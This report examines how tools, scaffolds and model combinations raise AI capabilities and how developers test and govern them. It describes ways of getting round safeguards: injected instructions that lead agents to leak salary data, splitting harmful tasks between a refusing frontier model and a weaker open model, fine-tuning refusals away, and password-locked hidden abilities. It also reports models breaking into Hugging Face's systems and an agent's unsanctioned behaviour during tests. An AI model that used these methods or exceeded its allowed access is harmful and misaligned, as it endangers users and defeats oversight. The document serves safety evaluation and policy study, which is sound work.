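Most random pairs caused none of the harm the researchers were looking for, but harmful pairs were not extremely rare. A set of 100 tools contains 4,950 pairs, and if 3.1% of them were harmful, there would be about 150 harmful pairs. Someone who looks for tools with complementary functions can find these pairs much more efficiently than by picking at random, and defenders can use the same information to decide what to test.

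The rates also depend on the model and the prompt. When the prompt hinted at how the chosen skills might connect, 27.9% of runs caused harm with a DeepSeek model and 9.7% with the older GPT-4o mini. In a separate test, the success rate with harmless prompts rose from 17.0% to 52.3% after the researchers made small changes to the skills in the chosen pairs. More than 90% of the skills still passed each scanner.

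### Permissions that can only narrow

A system can also track where data goes while the agent is working, so nobody has to predict every combination in advance. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. The program sits between the agent and its tools and requires no changes to either.

Each piece of data carries a list of permitted destinations. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only to destinations that appear on all their lists and that the tool's own description allows. In symbols, if tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, then

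B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where B is a list of permitted destinations, Pass(t) is the longest list the tool allows for its output, and ∩ keeps only the entries that two lists have in common. In the office manager's case, the lists might look like this:

| Data | Show to the manager | Save in a company folder | Email outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff salaries | Yes | Yes | No |
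| Web page about pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | Yes | No |

However many times the agent summarises, reformats or translates the salaries, no step will add outside email to the list of permitted destinations. Jiang and colleagues prove that the program allows data to go somewhere without a special exemption only if every source that contributed to the data permitted that destination from the start. The proof is short because each step can only remove destinations. The program blocks the forbidden email even if the model follows the hidden instruction completely.

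The program can't trace an output to the parts of the model's text that led to it, so once the model has read the salaries, the program applies their restrictions to everything the model writes afterwards. This blocks some legitimate work. On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, the rate of unnecessary blocks was 45%, and clearing the restrictions between tasks reduced it to 20%.

The main experiment used 82 tasks. Of these, 56 included an attack meant to move data somewhere it should not go, and the other 26 were ordinary jobs such as writing a report from several sources. Jiang and colleagues ran five models three times on each task, with and without ChainCaps.

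| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The researchers chose tasks that stress combinations of tools, so the failure rates of 25% to 68% do not represent everyday use. The improvement with the program is more informative, because each model faced the same tasks with and without it. There is also evidence of such flaws in real products. ChainFuzzer, a study that Jiang and colleagues cite, found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 agent applications.

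ChainCaps depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. In a separate test, it blocked every attack and completed every ordinary task when experts wrote the descriptions. It blocked 90.9% of the attacks with descriptions written from a checklist, but only 27.3% with naive descriptions, and half of the ordinary tasks then failed. This is a serious limitation when users pick tools from thousands of suppliers, some of whom may describe their tools carelessly or dishonestly.

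Most of the remaining successful attacks used code or the command line, where data can move without passing through the program. These are also some of the most useful tools an agent can have, so many capable agents will need further protection at the level of the operating system or the network. Jiang and colleagues had testers try to evade ChainCaps, and it blocked all 14 attempts. That is a small test, given that many defences with near-perfect early results later failed against persistent attackers.

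### Models that are safe separately

ChainCaps can protect users from strangers, but it can't stop a user who wants to cause harm and controls the scaffold. Such a user can leave ChainCaps out and combine any available models and tools.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies users who combine two models. A frontier model is capable but refuses harmful requests, while a weaker open-weight model may comply but lack the necessary skill. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless by itself and a harmful part that is easy. A user can give the harmful part to the weaker model and the difficult part to the frontier model, without asking the frontier model for anything it should refuse.

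The researchers tested this on several tasks, including writing code with a deliberate security flaw. For each pair below, the figure for a single model is its better result from doing the task all at once or in parts.

| Task | Frontier model alone | Weaker model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B | 0% | 3% | 43% |
| Flawed code, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral 7B | 0% | 24% | 50% |
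| Flawed code, Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 25% | 31% |
| Hacking scripts, Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral 8x7B | 2% | 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The single models could also split the task into parts, so splitting alone does not explain the gains. But the jump from 3% to 43% was the largest in the coding experiment. Mixtral could already produce flawed code a quarter of the time on its own, and combining it with Opus added only 6 percentage points. As open-weight models improve, they may need less help with tasks like these, while combinations make harder tasks possible. In these experiments, success generally rose when either model was more capable.

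The coding results have weaknesses. A language model wrote the programming questions, and GPT-4 judged the answers because experts would have been too expensive. For the image results, Jones and colleagues labelled the pictures themselves, without knowing how each had been made. Another weakness is that they did not try every way of getting round the frontier models' refusals, and for some tasks a direct attack might have worked better than a combination.

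Safeguards on the weaker model are unlikely to solve the problem, because users can remove them if the model is open-weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Training a weaker model on a frontier model's harmless answers can also make it more dangerous. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open-weight model on such answers closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model on dangerous chemistry tasks.

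Jones and colleagues concluded that developers should test models in combination and keep reassessing them after release, because every new model can be combined with existing ones. A frontier model can become more dangerous without changing if another company releases a model that complements it.

Some researchers have looked for defences that consider many requests together, since each may look innocent by itself. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives a way to test them, and *TwinGate* (2026) proposes one for services that can't trace requests to individual users. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) finds that even an ideal defence of this kind is limited, because the service can't know which answers will end up with the same person. If the service may refuse only a small, fixed share of legitimate requests, an attacker who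 can keep retrying will almost certainly succeed eventually.

Combining models makes detection harder still. The frontier model's developer receives only the harmless requests, while the weaker model may run on the attacker's own computer. The developer could refuse more of them, but programmers and scientists make the same requests for legitimate reasons. Jones and colleagues therefore argue that developers should weigh an ability's benefits against the harm it could enable in combination, even if the model itself never produces anything harmful.

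## How can a model be tested for tools it does not yet have?

A developer can test a model before release only with tools and companion models that already exist. This limitation is part of what Anderljung and colleagues call the unexpected capabilities problem, in which dangerous abilities can appear without warning during a model's development or after its release. A general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all, and later enhancements can cause jumps in capability that the earlier tests did not cover.

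Some enhancements need no new software. Users discovered, for example, that language models solve problems much better if the prompt tells them to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues also expected the tools to improve. They suggested in 2023, when models mostly used tools designed for people, that companies might start designing tools for models, which would speed up the gains. The servers that developers now write for the Model Context Protocol are tools of this kind.

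### Why a test result is a lower bound

Suppose a model with a search engine and a code interpreter completes 25% of a set of dangerous tasks. It can do at least that well with those tools, but someone may later find a tool that lets it do much better. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any measurement of a dangerous ability as a lower bound on what is possible. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability applies only to one test configuration if it omits how the researchers set up the model. According to *The Elicitation Game* (2025), there are numerous cases of people drawing out abilities that a model already had, sometimes long after its release.

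A score can also be too high. The model may have memorised solutions from its training data, or it may have been lucky over a small number of runs. If an agent succeeds in 5 of 20 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The test may also be easier than the real task. AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, was easier in one respect because nobody was defending it. So the lower bound applies to how well the model may later do on the same test, and not to how much harm it could cause, which is harder to estimate.

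### Testing with the best tools available

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of during a test. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best enhancements available, so that the test at least covers what a skilled user could already achieve. METR (2024) published example guidelines for doing this, which come down to five steps:

1. Give the model the best available scaffold and tools, including at least a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to manage tasks too long for its context.
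2. Run the agent on practice tasks, find out why it fails, and improve the model or the scaffold.
3. Run the improved agent on separate test tasks, in case the improvements suit only the practice tasks.
4. Read every test run that fell short of the best possible score, and treat each failure according to its cause.
5. Declare that you know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that any safety margin is large enough.

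The fourth step is necessary because many failures have little to do with a model's ability. An agent may refuse the task, stop to wait for a user's approval, or lose part of its instructions to a bug in the scaffold. METR calls these failures "spurious". Testers should fix the problem and run the task again, patch over the failure and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. But if the agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, testers should try to correct the weakness during practice and then count any failures that remain.

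UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found spurious failures, including both refusals and tool-use faults. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3 would also count as spurious failures, because the scaffold deleted the model's reasoning.

METR's method is weakest at accounting for future tools. It lets testers treat a failure as evidence that a model lacks a capability if fixing the failure would require a tool that takes a lot of work to identify or build. Singer and colleagues built such a tool, a software layer for network attacks. Before it existed, a tester who followed METR's guidelines carefully could have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly incapable of these attacks.

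METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that failures fall into the groups it proposed. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the recommended elicitation within a month. It warned that testers would underestimate a model's capability if they overlooked an easily fixed weakness, and overestimate it if they excused a genuine one.

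There is still little official guidance on testing agents. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document because scaffolds and isolated test environments raise extra problems. It referred readers to other sources, including METR's example protocol. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes a checklist covering pilot studies, baselines, prompts, scaffolds and fixes for obvious failures. UK AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

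Researchers can check an elicitation method by trying it on a model with a known hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* did this with models trained to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning worked best at drawing out the abilities without the password, so an outside tester who isn't allowed to fine-tune a model may miss something that a person with its weights could find. Fine-tuning can also fail, because a model might do a task better in its own inhuman way than by imitating human demonstrations, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out. A password experiment shows only whether testers can find an ability that is already complete, so it can't show what a model would do with a tool that nobody has made.

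### Giving testers an attacker's resources

A determined attacker may have more time, money or expertise than a tester. UK AISI uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. If a model could be stolen or published, METR recommends that testers also account for attackers retraining it.

Computing power is the easiest of these resources to reproduce, and it makes a large difference. UK AISI reports that, for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on two simulated attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The increase required no special skill from the person running the model. In another set of hacking tasks, UK AISI found that agents solved about 8% only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

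Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a test with a fixed budget may understate the capabilities of each new generation by a wider margin. The same applies to ordinary benchmarks. On TerminalBench, which tests work at the command line, UK AISI found that scores kept rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

Testers can't give a model the resources that will be available next year, which will include stronger models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compared scaffolds a model built for itself with scaffolds stronger models built for it. On one platform, the self-built scaffolds raised the score by 0.17 and those from stronger models raised it by 0.31. A developer testing its best model has no stronger model to build the scaffold, but a year later anyone may be able to use one.

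### Estimating what later tools will add

When testers don't have access to a future tool, they can still try to predict how much it would help. METR measured how much its own improvements to GPT-4 agents raised the agents' performance on a separate set of tasks, and proposed using the result for very rough forecasts. It noted that the estimate could be too high, because the tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents unusually well, or too low, because a team with access to the model's weights could probably have improved the agents much more.

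The gains from better elicitation can be large. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a low level of elicitation and 62.2% with a high level. The 29-point difference is for only one model on one test.

Testers can also look for a trend by adding tools to the same model in stages. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes four stages for coding agents, which start with no tools, then gain the ability to run tests, then to search code, and finally to write their own tools and keep them for later rounds. If each addition helps less than the one before, further tools may add little, but the paper argues that testers can safely infer this only for designs with a built-in limit, such as systems that merely generate more answers. A system that rewrites its own tools has no such limit, so a flat trend in the earlier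 stages is poor evidence about the last one.

Forecasts also need a test hard enough that the model can still improve its score. UK AISI could not put a firm upper limit on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because both models completed nearly all the longest tasks in its suite, which would take a person up to 12 hours. If a model already scores close to 100%, the test can't measure how much a better tool would add.

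METR suggests checking forecasts afterwards. A second team could try to beat the first team's result, and the developer could later compare its prediction with what people achieved. Doing this over several models would show how far the developer's estimates tend to miss, which it needs to know to choose a safety margin.

### Working out a safety buffer

A safety buffer is a margin that triggers safeguards before a model's measured ability reaches the level thought dangerous. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it completes 50% of a set of tasks, and expects later tools to add up to 20 percentage points. It should then apply safeguards from a measured score of 30%:

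trigger level = dangerous level − expected gain = 50% − 20% = 30%

Suppose a model scores 29% in the test, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. Whether that was the right decision depends on how much the tools turn out to add.

| Actual gain from later tools | The model's eventual score | Outcome | Trigger level that would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 39% | Not dangerous | 40% |
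| 20 points | 49% | Just below the dangerous level | 30% |
| 30 points | 59% | Dangerous, without safeguards | 20% |
| 40 points | 69% | Dangerous, without safeguards | 10% |

A 29-point gain, like the one Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed on SWE-bench Verified, would have taken this model from 29% to 58%. The buffer must also cover errors in the test itself. If the 29% score came from a few dozen runs, the model's true score might already have been close to 40% at release.

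A fixed number of points is a crude margin, because the points gained from the same improvement depend on how reliable the agent already is. By the arithmetic used earlier for the school trip, an agent that is 94% reliable on each step finishes a 20-step task 29% of the time. A tool that halves the agent's errors, making it 97% reliable on each step, raises that to 54%, a gain of 25 points. Halving the errors of an agent that already finishes 82% of the time adds only 9 points. Testers who know how reliable an agent is on each step can work out a more suitable margin than those who see only the final score.

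A buffer of this kind cannot deal with a missing step, such as the timetable in the school trip example, because the developer would have to put safeguards on a model that had never succeeded at anything. Testers can handle this case better by supplying the missing step themselves and letting the agent continue. METR allows testers to fix a failure this way if they decide to in advance. If the agent then finishes the task, the only thing it lacks is a tool for that step. But testers must first recognise which step is missing, and they may not realise that a tool could supply it.

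Some developers have built safety margins into their rules. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold met once the model passed half the tasks. Anthropic presented these figures as conservative. They mean a model meets the threshold sooner, but they aren't based on measurements of how much tools would add to its capability.

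Later policies have not been much more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for explaining how it took post-training enhancements into account. The developer had a safety buffer and said it might adjust its alert threshold if progress made the buffer inadequate. The reviewers wanted to know which enhancements the developer had used and how it had forecast their effects. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies a related assumption in developers' safety plans, which rely on tests for early, less dangerous versions of an ability. The plans assume that enough time and computing power separate the early version from the full one for the tests to give useful warning, but a new tool could close that gap within hours.

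A very large buffer, such as one that makes safeguards start at 10%, will also restrict many useful models that would never have become dangerous. How much caution is worthwhile depends partly on whether the developer can correct a mistake. With a closed model, it can add safeguards after a surprise. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it tightened security around the model months before anyone outside the company could use all its abilities. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer correct a mistake this way.

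### A worst-case test before publishing the weights

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier developers of open-weight models had often tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests, although users can easily train refusals away.

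The team imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model extensively but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. It then trained one version for biology with a web browser, and another for hacking with a browser and a command line.

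Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, an earlier closed model, to be below High in both fields, so Wallace and colleagues used it for comparison.

The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could use the browser. On OpenAI's four tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

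The hacking version barely improved, and its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. o3 did better on every hacking test where the models' scores differed. No model succeeded on simulated networks without hints. The model did not use the browser 74% of the time, and it found helpful information only 4% of the time. The team also had the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best, but neither this nor the other extra methods added more than four points. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical on a private copy of the software, but not against a live system where someone might notice.

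Many failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. METR's guidelines list giving up with plenty of budget left as a typical spurious failure. But here, extensive training on hacking challenges did not remove the problem, which suggests it was a genuine weakness of the model.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

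The study is a much stronger test than counting refusals, and its biology result is informative because the tool and the training did make the model more capable. The hacking result is less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and that more elaborate ones might have helped. They cite Singer and colleagues, whose layer helped with attacks across whole networks, the kind of task on which gpt-oss scored zero. The OpenAI study does not show whether gpt-oss would also have failed with that layer.

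Wallace and colleagues also had little data for some skills, and they did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. When they compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, they did not give those models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added.

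METR reviewed the method before the release. According to METR (2025), OpenAI asked only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR and the other reviewers could therefore improve the test, but a long project to build better attack tools was out of scope. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI's model card separately lists the outside recommendations that the company adopted and those it did not.

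Wallace and colleagues describe a more general problem with judging a release by what it adds. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look acceptable while the series reaches a dangerous level. They therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

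### When the test itself is dangerous

Good elicitation means giving a model powerful tools and removing its refusals, which can make the test itself dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach was connected to an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

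OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by immediately pausing work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume, and required stronger barriers between untrusted programs, its internal networks and the internet. In mid-August, many training and testing jobs for Astra were still on hold until they met the new standard. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of every evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

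Government testers have the same problem. UK AISI has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine hacking test. On 1 October 2026 it described security changes to its evaluations, though more work remains.

Stronger isolation makes these tests safer, but it can make them less realistic. If a model is cut off from the internet, testers can't see what it would do with live websites, remote services or other people's models. They can build imitations of some of these, as AISI does with its simulated networks, but the imitations contain only what the testers thought to include. A developer may therefore have to choose between a test that could cause harm and one that leaves out some of the tools attackers will use.

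## When does a new tool require a new safety decision?

No test before release can include every future tool, so a developer has to decide when to test a released model again. Many safety rules apply only when a company trains a model or first releases it. If the company adds a browser or a code interpreter six months later without changing the model, these rules will not apply to the combination.

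A safety rule tied to releases leaves a wider gap when tools connect automatically. Suppose a company releases an agent in January and adds support for the Model Context Protocol in March. The company can assess that change because it is updating its own product. In June, an automated laboratory publishes a server for the protocol, and the agent's users can now order experiments. The company released nothing in June, so the rule doesn't require it to test the agent again.

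### Why limits on training compute miss cheap enhancements

Two important AI laws set thresholds based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

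Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the EU limit of 10²⁵. It then uses another 1% of that compute to teach the model to use tools, which produces a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some tests. Davidson and colleagues found gains at least that large on selected tests for most of the enhancements they examined. On those tests, the model now performs like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the limit. But its training compute has risen only to 8.08 × 10²⁴, still below the limit. A scaffold or connector that requires no training would not raise training compute at all.

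The law covers a model above the limit from the start, but the model crosses the limit only once, so no one can use the limit to decide when to assess it again.

Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies should have to assess their models, because a company can estimate how much compute it will use before training begins, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. Deciding when to repeat an assessment requires another kind of trigger, such as a change in what the model can do or how people use it, or a set date.

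### What counts as a change

Twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI now has two such documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI complies with California's act and with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

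The table compares these rules with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Rule | Does a new tool on an unchanged model count? | Who decides? | How often is reassessment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, if it is significant enough to make earlier findings inapplicable | An internal advisory group settles unclear cases, and company leaders decide on release | No fixed interval |
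| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Yes, if it materially increases risk | OpenAI, with oversight by the board of its Irish company | OpenAI considers an update every six months, with exceptions |
| California's act | Only if it amounts to a substantial modification | The developer, using its own criteria | No fixed interval for a released model |
| Anthropic's policy | Through regular risk reports, not tool by tool | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Every three to six months |
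| Google DeepMind's framework | If monitoring after release shows that the safety argument needs updating | Corporate governance bodies | Regularly, with no fixed interval |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit rule for when a new tool requires a new safety decision. The rule applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are allowing users to fine-tune the model, publishing the weights, and adding "significant new features". The rule can also cover a new agent, even one OpenAI uses only internally, if the agent substantially advances what AI systems can do.

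These triggers apply only if the change could plausibly bring the model to a capability threshold that its existing safeguards do not address. Adding a calculator would almost never do this, but adding a command line might if OpenAI had judged the model too weak at hacking to need safeguards. A tool can also undermine an earlier decision without making the model more capable. The framework lists restrictions on internet and tool access as possible safeguards, and a new connector may remove the restriction that made the model acceptable.

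Some of OpenAI's thresholds also refer to tools. A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" to carry out the whole process of making certain biological threats without human help. Whether an unchanged model meets that definition could therefore depend on what laboratory equipment is available.

OpenAI sets no schedule for retesting released models. It treats each test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, watches for better ways to elicit them, and promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed". Its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers an unclear case and recommends what to do, but company leaders make the final decision and can act without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse their decisions.

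OpenAI's framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify Astra.

### Triggers in law and in other companies' policies

For models subject to EU law, OpenAI promises to update its safety report on a model if its reasons for accepting the risk have been "materially undermined", for example because the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The Code of Practice is more direct and lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that may require an update.

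OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies under the Code as similarly safe or safer. The first exception is hard to apply to new tools, because OpenAI can't be sure that a model's capabilities are unchanged unless it has tested the model with them. OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed.

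The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A new tool might therefore require an updated report in Europe without triggering OpenAI's own policy. The theft of a staff spreadsheet, as in the office manager example, would fall far below both thresholds.

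California requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial. OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with the California law, but the framework contains no separate definition of a substantial modification. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It will also be harder to prove that a company ignored its standard for substantial modifications if that standard is vague.

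Anthropic has relied more on set time intervals. Until February 2026, its policy called for a full assessment when a model's effective compute, which also accounts for better training methods, had risen fourfold, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic based the second trigger on time because it had no good way to measure the combined effect of those improvements. The third version of the policy introduced risk reports every three to six months.

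A regular review can catch a series of small improvements that would never trigger a reassessment individually. But it can be slow to catch a sudden change, because if somebody connects an important tool the day after a company finishes a review, six months may pass before the next one.

In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In later versions, the company promises regular evaluations but doesn't specify how often. It may also update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". A new tool could prompt such an update, but only after the company had noticed the tool's effects.

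### The ChatGPT agent decision

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 shows how a new set of tools can coincide with a new safety decision. The product could use websites, like Operator, and gather and analyse information from many sources, like an earlier product called deep research. It also had a terminal for running programs and could connect to users' other applications.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists Operator and deep research, two products whose main new feature was a tool, among the releases for which the company had already published safety findings. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that its o3 and o4-mini models were below the High level in biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT agent, which used a model from the o3 family, as High in biology, so the product needed stronger safeguards against misuse before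 release.

OpenAI trained a new model to use the tools together instead of just attaching them to o3. Unlike the experiment with Incalmo, the comparison therefore can't show how much of the move from one level to the next came from the tools and how much from the training.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since described this as a general practice, saying it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

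Other evidence suggests that the models themselves were already close to High. In its April framework, OpenAI wrote that its systems would soon be capable enough to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. In August 2025, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next general-purpose model, as High in biology. OpenAI would probably have needed the stronger safeguards within weeks even without releasing ChatGPT agent.

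The tools probably contributed to OpenAI's uncertainty. Its biology tests measure both how much useful information a system provides and how well it can use relevant tools, such as websites that sell materials. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for biology, part of the improvement came from its access to a browser. But the evidence does not show that combining the tools was decisive, or that o3 would have reached High with the same tools and no further training.

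The case is also only a partial test of OpenAI's rules, because it does not show whether OpenAI would have assessed an old model with a new connector. ChatGPT agent used a new frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, and the Preparedness Framework covers every such model, so OpenAI had to assess it regardless of its tools.

### How well do developers account for later enhancements?

The risk-assessment group SaferAI rated twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, using 65 criteria based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Two criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* are particularly relevant to tools. They cover how a company accounts for post-training enhancements when it assesses capabilities and how often it promises to repeat its evaluations.

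| Developer | Accounting for post-training enhancements | Frequency of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon, Cohere and xAI | 0% | 0% |

To do well on the first criterion, a company had to document how it included enhancements in its measurements, or state the size of its safety buffer and justify it with forecasts. No company scored above 50%. Microsoft earned its score by promising to repeat its evaluations at least every six months, so that they would reflect progress in "fine-tuning and tooling". Anthropic accounted for widely available enhancements when measuring a model's capabilities.

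A company can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Naver promised new evaluations every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold, but did not explain how it would account for new tools. OpenAI scored 90% on a third criterion, the thoroughness of its elicitation, but did not promise to repeat the work on a set schedule. The results of a careful test become less informative as tools improve, and repeating the test helps little unless it includes the new tools.

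SaferAI also found that most companies did not promise to monitor changes outside their own models, such as falling elicitation costs or more capable attackers. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. A company that monitors only its own model is unlikely to notice when an outsider builds a tool like Incalmo for that model.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more often than it has promised to. They also depend on the raters' judgement. Since the scoring, Anthropic has replaced its policy, and OpenAI's governance framework now includes the six-monthly check, at least for its most capable models in Europe.

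### Who is responsible when another company adds the tool?

Suppose a start-up pays to use a closed OpenAI model and connects it to laboratory robots. OpenAI has not released a new model or feature. The Preparedness Framework applies to new or updated deployments, and its example of a significant new feature most naturally describes something OpenAI adds itself. The governance framework likewise gives integrations into "OpenAI's systems" as its example. But OpenAI would have to update its European safety report if it had reasonable grounds to believe the robots had materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk.

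Under EU law, OpenAI remains the provider of the model. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the company responsible for complying with the Code, and OpenAI OpCo LLC as the one responsible under California's act. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. Connecting a robot takes no training compute, so the start-up does not take over OpenAI's duties for the model, though it may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, depending on what the system is for.

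California's act places its duties on companies that train frontier models. A start-up that only connects a tool to such a model is not a frontier developer under the act, even if the combination is much more dangerous than the model alone.

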